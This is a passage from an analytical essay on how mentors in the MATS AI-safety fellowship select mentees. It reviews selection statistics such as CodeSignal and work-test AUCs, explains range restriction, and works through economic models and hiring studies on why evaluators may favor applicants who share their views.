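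The table includes sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts that researchers hope to interpret separately.

| Application round | What Nanda favored | What he favored less |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Mostly sparse autoencoders | |
| February 2025 | Models that reason at length, the effects of fine-tuning, safety-relevant behavior, beating simpler methods at useful tasks | Sparse autoencoders, though he still accepted such projects |
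| August 2025 | High-level properties of models, practical applications | Complete reverse-engineering, and basic science unless it cleared a higher bar |
| Winter 2027 | Problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and that researchers can study on today's models | Ambitious interpretability, basic science |

The favored problems followed the mentor's views closely. In September 2025, Nanda described several earlier lines of research as fads, including some of his own work on toy models trained to do arithmetic. An applicant who had prepared by studying his early papers might have picked a problem he no longer considered worth much, and could have been at a disadvantage as a result. If the task selects for agreement, it selects for agreement with Nanda's current opinions.

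Nanda had evidence for changing his mind. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of the year, when it was mainly trying to improve measures such as how well the technique could reconstruct a model's activity. The team then began testing the technique on concrete tasks. It did well at suggesting unexpected explanations, but did worse than simple methods such as probes when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. A mentor who has seen this has good reason to mark down a project that uses sparse autoencoders where a probe would do.

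In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's change of strategy and called on more researchers to take the same approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that the case for the new approach is "quietly broken". The critic describes the older approach as a long-term bet that real understanding of neural networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. Someone taking that older approach would find it hard to show useful results within 12 hours.

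Nanda tells applicants that he is open to any application showing strong research skill but will be "more excited about those matching my research interests". Because those interests now follow from his pragmatic framing, this stated preference for certain topics is also, to some extent, a preference for the framing. But an applicant who doesn't share the framing can easily satisfy the topic preference by picking a problem from the public list.

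He also welcomes surprises, and in February 2025 he invited applicants to question the field's basic assumptions, such as whether models think in concepts at all. A skeptic could have applied with a good experiment on one of those assumptions. Nobody has published the grades by topic, so it is unclear whether projects from outside the list got lower grades than equally skillful ones from it.

### One applicant's interviews

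Most mentors can't give every applicant five weeks. The applicant who had twelve interviews and five offers in the summer 2024 cohort kept a record of what mentors asked. Most often, they asked for research ideas on a particular question they planned to study, on subjects such as deception, honesty or robustness, and then asked follow-up questions to make the ideas more concrete. Career plans also came up often, followed by practical arrangements and the applicant's own questions. Technical machine learning questions and questions about past work were less common. Some mentors asked nothing and used the time to answer the applicant's questions.

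Nobody asked applicants why they were interested in the mentor's stream, which would have been the easiest way to check for agreement. But brainstorming about the mentor's own question may favor people who accept its premise. Suppose a mentor asks how to catch a model that is hiding its goals. An applicant who shares the worry may already have thought about it for months, while one who thinks the question is confused has to invent an answer on the spot or use a 20-minute interview to argue about the premise. The skeptic can still do well by treating the question as a puzzle.

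Mentors were mostly interested in two projects on the applicant's résumé: a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and a set of tests, done at the evaluation organization METR, of how well AI systems can act autonomously. They asked much less about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. Relevant experience is useful, but people also tend to gain it by working with others in the field, and may pick up their framing along the way.

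The applicant regretted spending so much time on the details of mentors' old papers, because some mentors were now interested in unrelated topics. This is one person's account, and applicants the same mentors rejected might remember very different conversations.

### Tests that carry no agenda

CodeSignal is a standardized coding test, and someone can do well on it without having any opinion about alignment. MATS applicants took the same version in the three cohorts before summer 2026. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they were admitted and with how mentors later rated those who were.

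| Cohort | Applicants with scores | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correlation compares how fellows rank by test score and by mentor rating, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A better CodeSignal score made admission considerably more likely, but among admitted applicants the score was almost unrelated to their mentors' ratings.

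CodeSignal scores are probably linked to admission partly because they were used to select those cohorts. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS had already announced plans to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. By 2026, an internal analysis recommended that MATS drop CodeSignal or give it less weight, since the scores didn't predict performance. The Empirical track still has a coding assessment for the January 2027 cohort.

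Mentors' ratings measure more than research ability, though. Mentors rated fellows on skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". The ratings mostly rose and fell together, and MATS found that a single factor, which it interprets as overall quality, explained 60 to 70% of the variation. A mentor impressed by a fellow's commitment to the mission may therefore rate the research more highly too. If so, a test that doesn't measure that commitment will predict the ratings less well than it predicts the quality of the work.

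Nothing else in the applications predicted the ratings very well either. MATS says application data explain at most about 25% of the variation, but its figures for the three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%.

MATS also tried to test research taste on a problem that the applicant didn't choose. In summer 2026, many empirical streams used a standard exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Everyone faced the same scenario, so applicants couldn't gain by picking a mentor's favorite topic. The graders still had to decide what counts as a good evaluation, but any one mentor's agenda probably had less influence on the result.

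MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 people took the test, which predicted with an AUC of 0.63 whether at least one stream would rank them. Streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations and 12% of those who fell below them. But the scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlapped heavily. In MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, ranked applicants averaged 54.2 and the others 50.4.

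Another 24 people got the "cheated" label for misusing AI. Their average score was almost the same as that of the applicants who exceeded expectations, but streams ranked only three of them. The score alone would not have distinguished applicants with excellent taste from those who relied on a chatbot.

The nanobot test did only slightly better than MATS's composite score, which is a weighted total of research, technical and soft skills. The composite had an AUC of 0.62 among the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so each may measure something the other doesn't. Adding the test to the composite raised the AUC by about 0.045, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but the 95% interval narrowly included zero. A customized version of CodeSignal had an AUC of 0.61 in the same cohort. These figures don't measure how good the fellows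 turned out to be, since the summer 2026 program had only just started when MATS did the analysis.

The megastream's own five-hour research engineering task provided a separate check. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the composite correlated at 0.05 with the scores of the 87 people who completed the task, and CodeSignal correlated at 0.15. Both intervals included zero but were wide enough to allow a modest positive relationship. The stream evidently gave weight to the task, because the six people it chose averaged 31.8 and the 80 it rejected afterwards averaged 22.2. The null result shows only that two measures taken during selection were not clearly related, and neither measures how someone did as a fellow.

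### Why a useful test can look useless

All 87 people had already passed several stages of selection, so their composite scores were unusually close together, which is called range restriction. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it would look much less important to someone who studied only professional players, because almost all of them are tall.

If admission depends only on the test, and the relationship between test and performance is a straight line, the correlation among those admitted is

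r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Suppose r is 0.5, which would make the test very useful, and the program admits the top tenth of a bell-shaped distribution. Then u is about 0.41, and the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.23. A study of 70 fellows would fail to distinguish that correlation from zero about half the time.

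MATS's composite score shows a similar effect. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for predicting who was ranked across the whole empirical pool, but 0.68 among applicants who reached the mentors. The 0.82 is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the mentors. The 0.68 understates how well the composite would sort everyone who applied.

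Simple range restriction can't fully explain the CodeSignal result. It shrinks a positive correlation but doesn't make it negative, and the average correlation across the three cohorts, weighted by size, is about −0.09. That is close enough to zero to be chance, but it could also arise because mentors and reviewers let strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

Suppose applicants are either strong or weak at coding and either strongly or weakly committed to the mission, with equal numbers in all four combinations, so coding and commitment are unrelated. If a program admits everyone with at least one strength, all the weak coders it admits will be strongly committed, but only half the strong coders will be. Among the fellows, strong coders will then be less committed on average than weak coders, purely because of how the program chose them.

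At MATS, mentees' CodeSignal scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of their mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), though MATS calls the correlations with individual ratings small and inconsistent. Less committed applicants may have needed better coding scores to get in, or good coders may have been less committed from the start. The ratings can't be used to tell which, because mentors rated only the people they admitted.

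The best way to evaluate a test is to let in some people who would otherwise have been rejected. MATS did this on a small scale in summer 2026, when it sent 14 people to mentors outside the normal route because of their CodeSignal scores. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. The sample is very small, and being ranked is not the same as doing good research, but at least some mentors wanted good coders whom the composite would have screened out.

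## Why would a fair-minded mentor choose people who agree?

A mentor who only wants good research, and would choose a dissenter who seemed likely to do more of it, can still have reasons to pick like-minded people. Economists have modeled several such reasons, usually with an employer choosing workers or a manager taking advice. Their models can't show what alignment mentors actually do, but they help clarify when agreement should matter to a sensible mentor.

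### Leaving decisions to the mentee

Between meetings, a mentee makes dozens of decisions alone, such as which experiment to run next and when to give up on a method. The economist Eric Van den Steen argues in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* that when performance depends on correct decisions, people prefer to work with others who share their beliefs, because they expect those others to "do the right thing".

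Suppose a mentee has to choose between approach A, testing light tools such as probes, and approach B, reverse-engineering the whole model. Only one will work for this project, and the mentor is 80% sure it's A. A mentee who shares the mentor's view will choose A, so the mentor gives that mentee an 80% chance of choosing correctly. A mentee who disagrees will choose B, and the mentor gives that mentee only a 20% chance. An observer who considers A and B equally promising gives each mentee a 50% chance.

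If c is the mentor's confidence in A, the like-minded mentee's advantage in the mentor's eyes is

c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

This is 0.6 for a mentor who is 80% sure, 0.2 for one who is 60% sure, and 0 for the observer.

Such an advantage can outweigh a large difference in ability. Say the like-minded mentee has only a 50% chance of carrying out the chosen approach well, while the opponent is certain to. The mentor who is 80% sure of A expects success 40% of the time with the like-minded mentee (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% of the time with the opponent, so picks the weaker researcher. A mentor who is 60% sure expects 30% and 40%, and picks the opponent. The observer, who is 50% sure, expects 25% and 50%, and may suspect the first mentor of favoritism, though all three have reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

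A mentor who is worried about unsupervised decisions only needs a mentee who would make the same decisions, even if for different reasons. The bank engineer from the earlier example trusts probes and considers talk of a program's "goals" confused, but would choose A as reliably as the mentor's most loyal follower. The philosopher accepts the mentor's account of hidden goals but would work with pen and paper instead, so the mentor should prefer the engineer. Framing still matters where it changes decisions, and over three months it probably changes quite a few. For example, someone who doesn't believe in hidden goals might be satisfied with a probe that catches ordinary bugs.

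The advantage disappears if the mentor makes the important decisions, or if the mentee is willing to follow the mentor's approach despite doubts. Many newcomers probably are willing, since they came to learn.

Shared beliefs also have drawbacks. In *Culture Clash* (2010), Van den Steen finds that they increase delegation and effort in carrying out the work, but reduce experimentation and information collection. In the example, a mentor and mentee who both favor A have little reason to spend a week checking B. Even if the mentor's 80% confidence is well founded, they will be wrong in one project out of five, and they may take longer to notice.

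### Judging some applicants more accurately

A like-minded applicant may be easier to judge. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, describe employers who can assess applicants from their own group more accurately than applicants from other groups. These employers don't prefer their own group, and they know that the groups are equally able. Even so, when an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that person is likely to share the employer's background.

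In the model in Fain's *Screening Discrimination in a Broader Context* (2016), an employer gets more signals about applicants of the employer's own type, which makes both the excellent and the hopeless ones easier to recognize. The applicants ranked first and last are therefore almost always of that type. If the employer hires only from the top of the list, it doesn't matter who ranks at the bottom.

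Cornell and Welch wrote about culture, but a shared framing could have the same effect. An interpretability researcher can probably tell whether an applicant's experiment with probes is clever or routine, but may have no idea whether an epidemiologist's model of an outbreak is brilliant or just competent.

A worked example shows how large the effect could be. Half the applicants use the mentor's framing and half don't. True ability follows the same bell curve in both halves, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mentor sees a score equal to true ability plus noise. The score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from true ability, is 0.7 for applicants who use the mentor's framing and 0.3 for the rest. These reliabilities are invented. They are equivalent to the mentor having between five and six independent clues about an applicant who uses the framing for every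 equally good clue about one who doesn't.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) give the formulas in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. When average ability is 0, the best estimate of an applicant's ability is the score times its reliability. An applicant who scores 2 therefore gets an estimate of 1.4 if the mentor knows the framing well, and 0.6 if not. A mentor with nothing against the applicant would still give the lower estimate, because much of a high score from someone hard to judge is likely to be luck.

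The mentor discounts unfamiliar applicants' scores more heavily, so the estimates for them stay closer to the average. With a true variance of 1, the variance of the estimates equals the reliability, so their standard deviation is √0.7 (about 0.84) for the familiar group and √0.3 (about 0.55) for the unfamiliar group.

The mentor then admits everyone whose estimated ability is above some bar t, which is the same for both groups. The share of a group that gets in is

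1 − Φ(t / √λ)

where λ is the group's reliability and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since the groups are equally large, the right bar is the one at which the average of the two shares equals the acceptance rate.

| Acceptance rate | Bar (t) | Share of familiar group admitted | Share of other group admitted | Places filled by familiar group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.29 | 36.3% | 29.7% | 55% |
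| 5% | 1.16 | 8.3% | 1.7% | 83% |

The index of inbreeding homophily is 0.10 in the first row and 0.66 in the second, although the mentor and the applicants are the same in both. The acceptance rates in the two rows are close to MATS's rates in summer 2022 and in recent years. If the real reliabilities differ by anything close to the amount assumed here, a mentor's intake could have become much more like-minded without any change in how the mentor judged people.

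The result depends on the mentor discounting unclear evidence. Emelianov and colleagues find the opposite pattern when a decision maker just picks the highest raw scores. Noise produces extreme scores, so the group that is harder to judge gets more than its share of places when few applicants are accepted. With the invented reliabilities, a mentor who picked this way would give the familiar group only about 17% of places if 5% of applicants were accepted. A mentor who is easily impressed by unfamiliar fields may therefore favor outsiders. Both patterns reverse when more than half of the applicants get in.

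Being hard to judge can also discourage people from trying. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) recounts an earlier model in which workers choose how much effort to put in and an employer pays them according to their estimated quality. Workers whose quality is harder to measure put in less effort and earn less on average. In the worked example, one extra unit of real ability raises the mentor's estimate by 0.7 for a familiar applicant but only 0.3 for an unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar applicant gains less by improving.

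Fain points out that Cornell and Welch's main model has a single employer, who always gets the preferred applicant. In Fain's simulation, employers of both types compete for workers, and every employer can read some of the information about them, such as years of education. A matching procedure pairs workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. The employers become segregated by type, and more so as their advantage in judging their own type increases, but median wages and anyone's chance of finding work change little.

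Fain's version is closer to a fellowship such as MATS, which also uses rankings from both sides to match people. If the result carries over, applicants with an unusual framing may do about as well as anyone else, as long as enough mentors share it. Applicants whose framing no mentor shares are like Cornell and Welch's outsiders.

### Agreement as evidence of ability

A mentor might also take agreement as a sign that an applicant is good. If the mentor's framing is right, people who are better at working out what is true should accept it more often. For the same reason, few physicists would hire an assistant who rejected the conservation of energy.

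Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, describe something similar with advice. A decision maker who is unsure of an adviser's competence and receives evidence that seemed unlikely beforehand will partly change their mind and partly conclude that the adviser is incompetent. Che and Kartik expect people who are more confident in their own opinions to attribute more of the surprise to incompetence.

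Bayes' rule gives the condition under which agreement is evidence of ability:

odds of being able, given agreement = prior odds × P(agrees | able) / P(agrees | less able)

The fraction on the right has to be greater than 1, which means able people must be more likely to agree than less able people are.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of applicants are able, and that 60% of able people accept the framing if it is right but only 20% do if it is wrong. Less able people accept it 40% of the time either way, because they go by whatever they happen to have read. A mentor who is 80% sure of the framing expects 52% of able people to accept it (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%), so the fraction is 52/40, or 1.3. Agreement then raises the chance that an applicant is able from 20% to about 25%, and disagreement lowers it to about 17%.

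An observer who gives the framing a 50% chance expects 40% of both groups to accept it, so they learn nothing about an applicant's ability from agreement. Someone who gives it a 20% chance gets a fraction of 0.7 and should count agreement against the applicant. As with delegation, the preference for agreement comes entirely from the mentor's confidence in the framing.

Even if the framing is right, agreeing with it may not be evidence of ability. People may accept it mainly because of where they studied, or less able people may be quicker to defer to a famous researcher. The philosopher reached the mentor's view alone, which is better evidence of ability than picking it up from the mentor's papers.

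Agreement also matters less when the mentor has other good evidence of ability. If a long work test has already made the mentor 90% sure that an applicant is able, agreement raises this only to 92%, and disagreement lowers it only to 88%. A mentor with only a form and a 15-minute interview has more reason to rely on agreement.

The reasoning becomes circular if the mentor uses the same agreement twice. In the example, a mentor who learns that a randomly chosen applicant accepts the framing can justifiably raise their confidence in it from 80% to 83%. But if the mentor first concludes from this agreement that the applicant is able, and then counts an able person's agreement as new evidence for the framing, their confidence rises to 92%. At 92%, the next applicant's agreement looks like better evidence of ability, with a fraction of 1.42 instead of 1.3, and the mentor can repeat the mistake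 with more confidence.

If a mentor admits only people who accept the framing, all of the mentor's past mentees will have accepted it, whether or not it is true. Their agreement at admission is therefore no evidence for the framing, however talented they are. To avoid circular reasoning, the mentor needs evidence of ability that doesn't depend on the framing, such as a valid proof or a prediction that came true.

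### Saving the mentor's time

Mentees who use terms the same way as their mentor need less explanation. If a mentor has one hour a week for each mentee over twelve weeks and spends three of those hours explaining basic concepts, that takes up a quarter of the supervision time. If the work continues for another 24 weeks at the same rate, those three hours are only about 8% of the total.

Van den Steen's *Culture Clash* lists less monitoring, faster coordination and more communication among the effects of shared beliefs and values. This is only indirect support for the idea that like-minded mentees are easier to supervise, because the theory is about beliefs shared within companies, not vocabulary.

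The distinction matters for the critic in the earlier example, who has read everything the mentor has published and believes it is all mistaken. The critic doesn't need the basics explained, and although arguing might use up the time saved, a mentor who only wants to avoid teaching the basics has no reason to reject the critic. The epidemiologist would take more time to teach, even if she accepted the framing as soon as she heard it.

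Mentors can also save this time without selecting like-minded applicants. A reading course before the program, or preparation like the three weeks in Nanda's stream, teaches the vocabulary to people who lack it. If mentors still strongly prefer like-minded applicants after such a course, saving time is probably not their main reason.

### Applicants who tell mentors what they think already

Applicants may also conform to the mentor's opinions, because they want the place and can often find out what the mentor thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor evaluates their performance subjectively.

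Overcoming Bias's *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate. The boss has a less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee wants to predict what the boss believes.

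Suppose an application requires an estimate of the share of models with hidden goals that a probe would catch. The applicant's experiments suggest 30%, but the mentor has said on a podcast that it's probably around 70%. If the mentor marks answers by how sensible they seem, the applicant will score best by writing 70%. An applicant who doesn't know the mentor's view does best to give an honest estimate, because it is also their best guess at what another careful person would conclude. Mentors who publish their opinions help applicants choose a suitable stream, but also make it easier for applicants to flatter them.

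This can happen even if the mentor doesn't enjoy flattery. In Prendergast's model, workers want to conform because the firm has to give them a reason to make an effort. A boss who rewarded every answer equally would remove the reason to lie, but also the reason to investigate. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without incentive contracts, because workers then stay honest.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz reply that the firm can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker by using what they call integrity contracts. It's hard to see how a mentor could put such a contract into an application form, though, since the only reward is a place and the mentor has to award it within weeks.

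Judging applicants against the facts may not be enough either. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who want to be thought well informed, and whose reputation depends on both what they report and what turns out to be true. Such experts typically don't want to report truthfully, and can credibly communicate only part of what they know. For example, an applicant with weak evidence for a surprising conclusion might prefer to give the answer most likely to look right later. In alignment, the facts about advanced AI may also not be known until long after the mentor has filled the place.

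Applicants can also conform in what they propose to work on. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who knows more than the principal about several projects and recommends one. When the principal has a moderately good alternative to all of them, the agent slants the recommendation toward projects that look better to the principal, even when another project would be better for both. A mentor's alternative is to take another applicant. An applicant with an odd idea that the mentor would come to love may therefore propose a safe project from the mentor's public list instead.

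If most applicants do this, agreement in an application stops being evidence of ability. When able and less able applicants all claim to accept the framing, the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1. A stream may also be less like-minded than it looks from the applications, because some mentees only pretended to agree. They might have chosen better projects if they had known that the mentor didn't mind disagreement.

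### Why a dissenter may work harder

The main result in *Opinions as Incentives* supports choosing an adviser who disagrees. Che and Kartik model a decision maker who relies on an adviser for evidence. Both want the decision to match the facts, but they start with different opinions about what the facts are, and each knows the other's. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence and whether to reveal any that turns up.

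If all advisers put the same effort into finding evidence, the best adviser would be a like-minded one, who has no reason to hide any of it. But a dissenter has more reason to look for evidence, because they think the decision maker is about to make a mistake and expect good evidence to show this, whereas a like-minded adviser expects the decision maker to be about right already.

In Che and Kartik's model, the cost of a wrong decision is the square of its distance from the truth. If everyone can see the evidence as soon as the adviser finds it, the adviser's gain from finding it is

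(reduction in uncertainty) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

Here μ is the distance between the two opinions, and ρ is the weight both people would give to new evidence instead of their earlier opinions. Suppose ρ is 0.5, μ is 1 for the dissenter, and the reduction in uncertainty is worth 0.5 to anyone. The dissenter expects the decision to be off by 1 without evidence and by 0.5 with it. The squared difference falls from 1 to 0.25, so persuasion adds 0.75 to the 0.5, making the evidence worth 1.25 to the dissenter but only 0.5 to the like-minded adviser.

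When advisers can hide evidence, dissenters have a further reason to look for it. Dissenters tend to withhold results that would move the decision away from what they want. The decision maker knows this, so if a dissenter reports nothing, the decision maker suspects that something was withheld and moves the decision further from the dissenter's opinion. To avoid this, the dissenter works harder to find evidence to report.

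A decision maker gets more investigation from an adviser who disagrees, but sees less of what that adviser finds. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is better than none, because when the difference of opinion is small, the extra effort outweighs the little evidence the adviser hides. They prove that a large difference is better still only where nobody can hide the evidence, and even that result depends on the decision maker taking the evidence seriously.

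The result holds only under certain conditions, some of which fit a fellowship better than others:

- The adviser's effort has to be costly, and the decision maker can't observe it or pay for it directly. This fits research quite well, since a mentor can rarely tell a lazy week from an unlucky one.
- The adviser can hide evidence but can't fake it, and both sides agree on what it means. A proof is like this. Experiments on hidden goals often aren't, because researchers with different framings may disagree about what the result shows.
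- The two must disagree about the facts while wanting the same outcome. Someone who differs only slightly in what they want, perhaps caring more about publishing a paper, hides evidence without the same drive to persuade, and need not be any better than a like-minded adviser.
- The decision maker has to listen. If they tend to ignore uncomfortable results or put them down to incompetence, an adviser with very different opinions expects to be ignored and has less reason to try. Che and Kartik find that a slight difference is still worthwhile as long as this tendency isn't too strong.
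- The decision maker must keep the final decision. An adviser who can simply do what they think is right doesn't need to persuade anyone.

The last condition largely reconciles Che and Kartik's result with Van den Steen's. Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker who is going to delegate should choose a like-minded adviser, but would do better still to keep control and choose someone who disagrees slightly. A mentor who sees a mentee for an hour a week has probably delegated most of the daily decisions. But the mentor still decides which projects to offer next year and what to believe about the agenda, and Che and Kartik note that the "decision" in their model can simply be the opinion an audience forms. A mentee who disagrees might therefore be more useful for finding out whether the mentor's project was a good idea, even if they run it less well.

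Dissenters also have to want the job. In the model, someone who disagrees expects to be less happy with the result and may need more pay to take part. Che and Kartik show that choosing a dissenter can still be worthwhile, for example when the dissenter expects the place to go otherwise to someone who agrees more with the person choosing. An applicant who thinks a stream is badly mistaken might accept an offer to keep the place from going to someone who agrees with it.

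Their evidence from real decisions is slight. In a simple regression, they found that majority opinions of the U.S. Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent. This fits the idea that people work harder to persuade when others disagree, but hard cases might produce both longer opinions and more dissent.

### Telling the reasons apart

The different reasons for choosing like-minded people would favor different applicants, so comparing how mentors treat people like the engineer, the philosopher and the critic would help show which reasons influence their choices.

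| Mentor's reason | Who should do well | When agreement should matter most | What should reduce its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions | The engineer, who would also choose probes | The mentor is sure of the method and the mentee works alone | The mentor makes the main decisions |
| Judging familiar work better | The critic and the engineer, whose work the mentor can judge | There are very few places | A test that measures everyone equally well |
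| Agreement as evidence of ability | The philosopher, who reached the framing alone | The mentor is sure of the framing and knows little else about the applicant | A long, informative work test |
| Saving supervision time | The critic, who knows every term | The mentor has little time | A preparatory course or a longer program |

The most useful comparison is probably between the critic and a believer who is equally able and has done equally good work. If the mentor ranks them about the same, the mentor cares more about familiarity than belief. If the mentor ranks the believer well ahead, a better explanation is that the mentor worries about delegating work to someone who disagrees, or treats agreement as evidence of good judgment. To distinguish these two, a program could tell the mentor that the critic will use whatever method the mentor chooses. This should help the critic if the mentor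 was worried about delegation, and make little difference if the mentor took the disagreement as a sign of poor judgment.

Mentors' complete rankings would be better evidence of why they choose like-minded applicants than their lists of wanted applicants. If a mentor can judge like-minded applicants more accurately and takes this into account, those applicants should be concentrated at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. If the mentor prefers agreement for some other reason, like-minded applicants should rank higher throughout.

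Mentees' performance after admission may also help show whether a mentor holds dissenters to a higher standard. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) describes an outcome test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a selector demands more from one group, its admitted members should outperform the others who get in. In one of Arbuzov's simulated examples, admitted members of the group facing a biased selector have an average success chance of 34%, compared with 18% for the favored group. Likewise, if a mentor accepts dissenters only when they are exceptional, those dissenters should outperform the mentor's other mentees.

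The averages can wrongly suggest, though, that the mentor lowered the bar for outsiders. In the worked example with 5% acceptance, the mentor applies the same bar of 1.16 to both groups. Yet the familiar applicants who get in have an average true ability of 1.54, and the others 1.36, because the mentor can identify more of the outstanding people in the familiar group. Comparing the people who only just got in would be fairer, but each mentor has so few of them that a program would have to combine data from many streams.

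Arbuzov also warns that a gap in performance doesn't establish bias when the groups differ in average ability to begin with. This is a particular problem here, because the mentor and the dissenters disagree partly about whether people who accept the framing are more able. Someone other than the mentor would also have to rate performance, because the mentor could reward agreement a second time.

A program could measure how much applicants conform by asking for their opinions twice, first in an anonymous survey before they choose a stream and again in the application that the mentor reads. If the answers move toward the mentor's published views, some applicants are probably writing what they think the mentor wants to hear. A few may have changed their minds while doing the reading, so the program should also randomly assign some applicants to answer the second set of questions anonymously after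 the same reading. Any difference between the two groups' second answers would be due to the mentor seeing who wrote them.

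## What has been measured in hiring, graduate admission and peer review?

Most of the evidence on whether evaluators favor people like themselves comes from outside alignment. Researchers have questioned recruiters, watched professors admit doctoral students, and compared reviewers' scores for papers and grant applications. Only some of this work is about shared ideas, and the rest is about shared hobbies or colleagues, which may affect choices differently.

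### Hiring for fit

*Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) found that recruiters at elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms often cared more about whether a candidate resembled them than about who would be most productive. Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm, where she heard the hiring committee discuss candidates.

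The recruiters called the quality they wanted "fit". About four in five imagined being stranded with the candidate, usually at an airport, and considered whether they would enjoy that person's company. When Rivera asked them to rank their criteria for job interviews, fit came first for 30 of the 40 from law firms, 26 of the 40 from banks and 16 of the 40 from consulting firms.

Fit mostly meant similar leisure interests, experiences and manners, and had little to do with beliefs about the work. One banker ranked a fictional applicant first because she played squash. A mentor who wants mentees to share their views about hidden goals in AI systems has a better reason than the banker did, so the figures for fit are weak evidence of how common the mentor's preference is.

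Some of the recruiters' preferences did concern ways of thinking. A consulting director told Rivera that interviewers who were very fast at math wanted to hire people like themselves, while intuitive interviewers wanted other intuitive people. Recruiters with a background in finance or engineering thought it was the best preparation for the job, and recruiters without one disagreed. Many deliberately favored people like themselves, using their own success as a guide because they had no reliable way to predict who would succeed. A mentor who has had good results with probes could easily reason the same way.

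Similarity also gave recruiters real information. A banker who had gone to Yale knew that one of its majors was much harder than it sounded, and could give an applicant credit that other interviewers might have withheld. Cornell and Welch assumed this advantage in their model.

The consulting firms gave candidates a business problem to solve for 20 to 30 minutes, while the law firms only talked with them. This may be why consultants put fit first less often than lawyers did, but the firms also differ in many other ways. The business problem didn't remove the preference for fit. One manager sent a candidate with a mediocre solution to the next round because he expected the candidate to become "everyone's best friend".

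Rivera couldn't sit in on the interviews, and she saw only one firm from the inside. The fictional résumés she showed recruiters differed in several ways at once, so she couldn't measure how much a shared interest raised a candidate's chance of an offer. She also didn't follow the people who were hired, who may have been just as good as those the firms rejected.

### Doctoral admission

Doctoral admission is more like a fellowship, because professors choose future researchers in their own field. For *Inside Graduate Admissions*, Posselt spent two years observing and interviewing admissions committees in ten top-ranked doctoral programs, from astrophysics to philosophy. Professors first narrowed the pool using academic achievements, such as test scores, and then considered many other factors. This was partly because many applicants met the academic standard, and partly because professors saw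 admission as a chance to shape the future of their department and discipline. A mentor with an agenda to promote may see choosing mentees the same way.

The final choices could be fairly arbitrary. After three hours, one philosophy committee accepted its administrative assistant's suggestion to set the cutoff at an average rating of 2.4. One professor had objected that any cutoff would look arbitrary, and another agreed that it was artificial.

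According to ETS, which runs the GRE admission test, Posselt argues that many professors rely on "fit" in the last stages of admission, much as recruiters in law and finance do. Ju reports in *In grad school admissions, whom you know still matters a lot* that Posselt later found that committees favored applicants whose recommenders they knew, personally or by reputation. A letter is easier to interpret when the reader knows how generous its writer usually is, so this preference isn't necessarily favoritism. But students of people the committee knows may also have learned to see the field as the committee does.

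### Panels that try to be fair

In *How Professors Think*, her study of panels that award research fellowships, Lamont argues that reviewers favor work like their own more than they realize. Some do notice it, including one panelist who loved a proposal about food, suspected this was because it resonated with their own life, and worried that excellence tends to be "what looks most like you".

Lamont also thinks that panelists try hard to overcome their biases. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) describes how they do it, based on 81 interviews about twelve panels in the social sciences and humanities, where scholars disagree about what counts as knowledge. Some think authors should acknowledge how their own identity and politics shape their theories, while others think a theory should come from the evidence, regardless of who collected it. Yet almost every panelist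 considered the deliberations fair.

The panelists thought fairness meant judging each proposal by the standards of its own field. Mallard and colleagues call this "cognitive contextualization" and contrast it with applying the same criteria to everyone. An alignment mentor who followed this rule would judge a mathematician's application by its proofs and an engineer's by its experiments, even if the mentor thought only one of these approaches would ever help with alignment.

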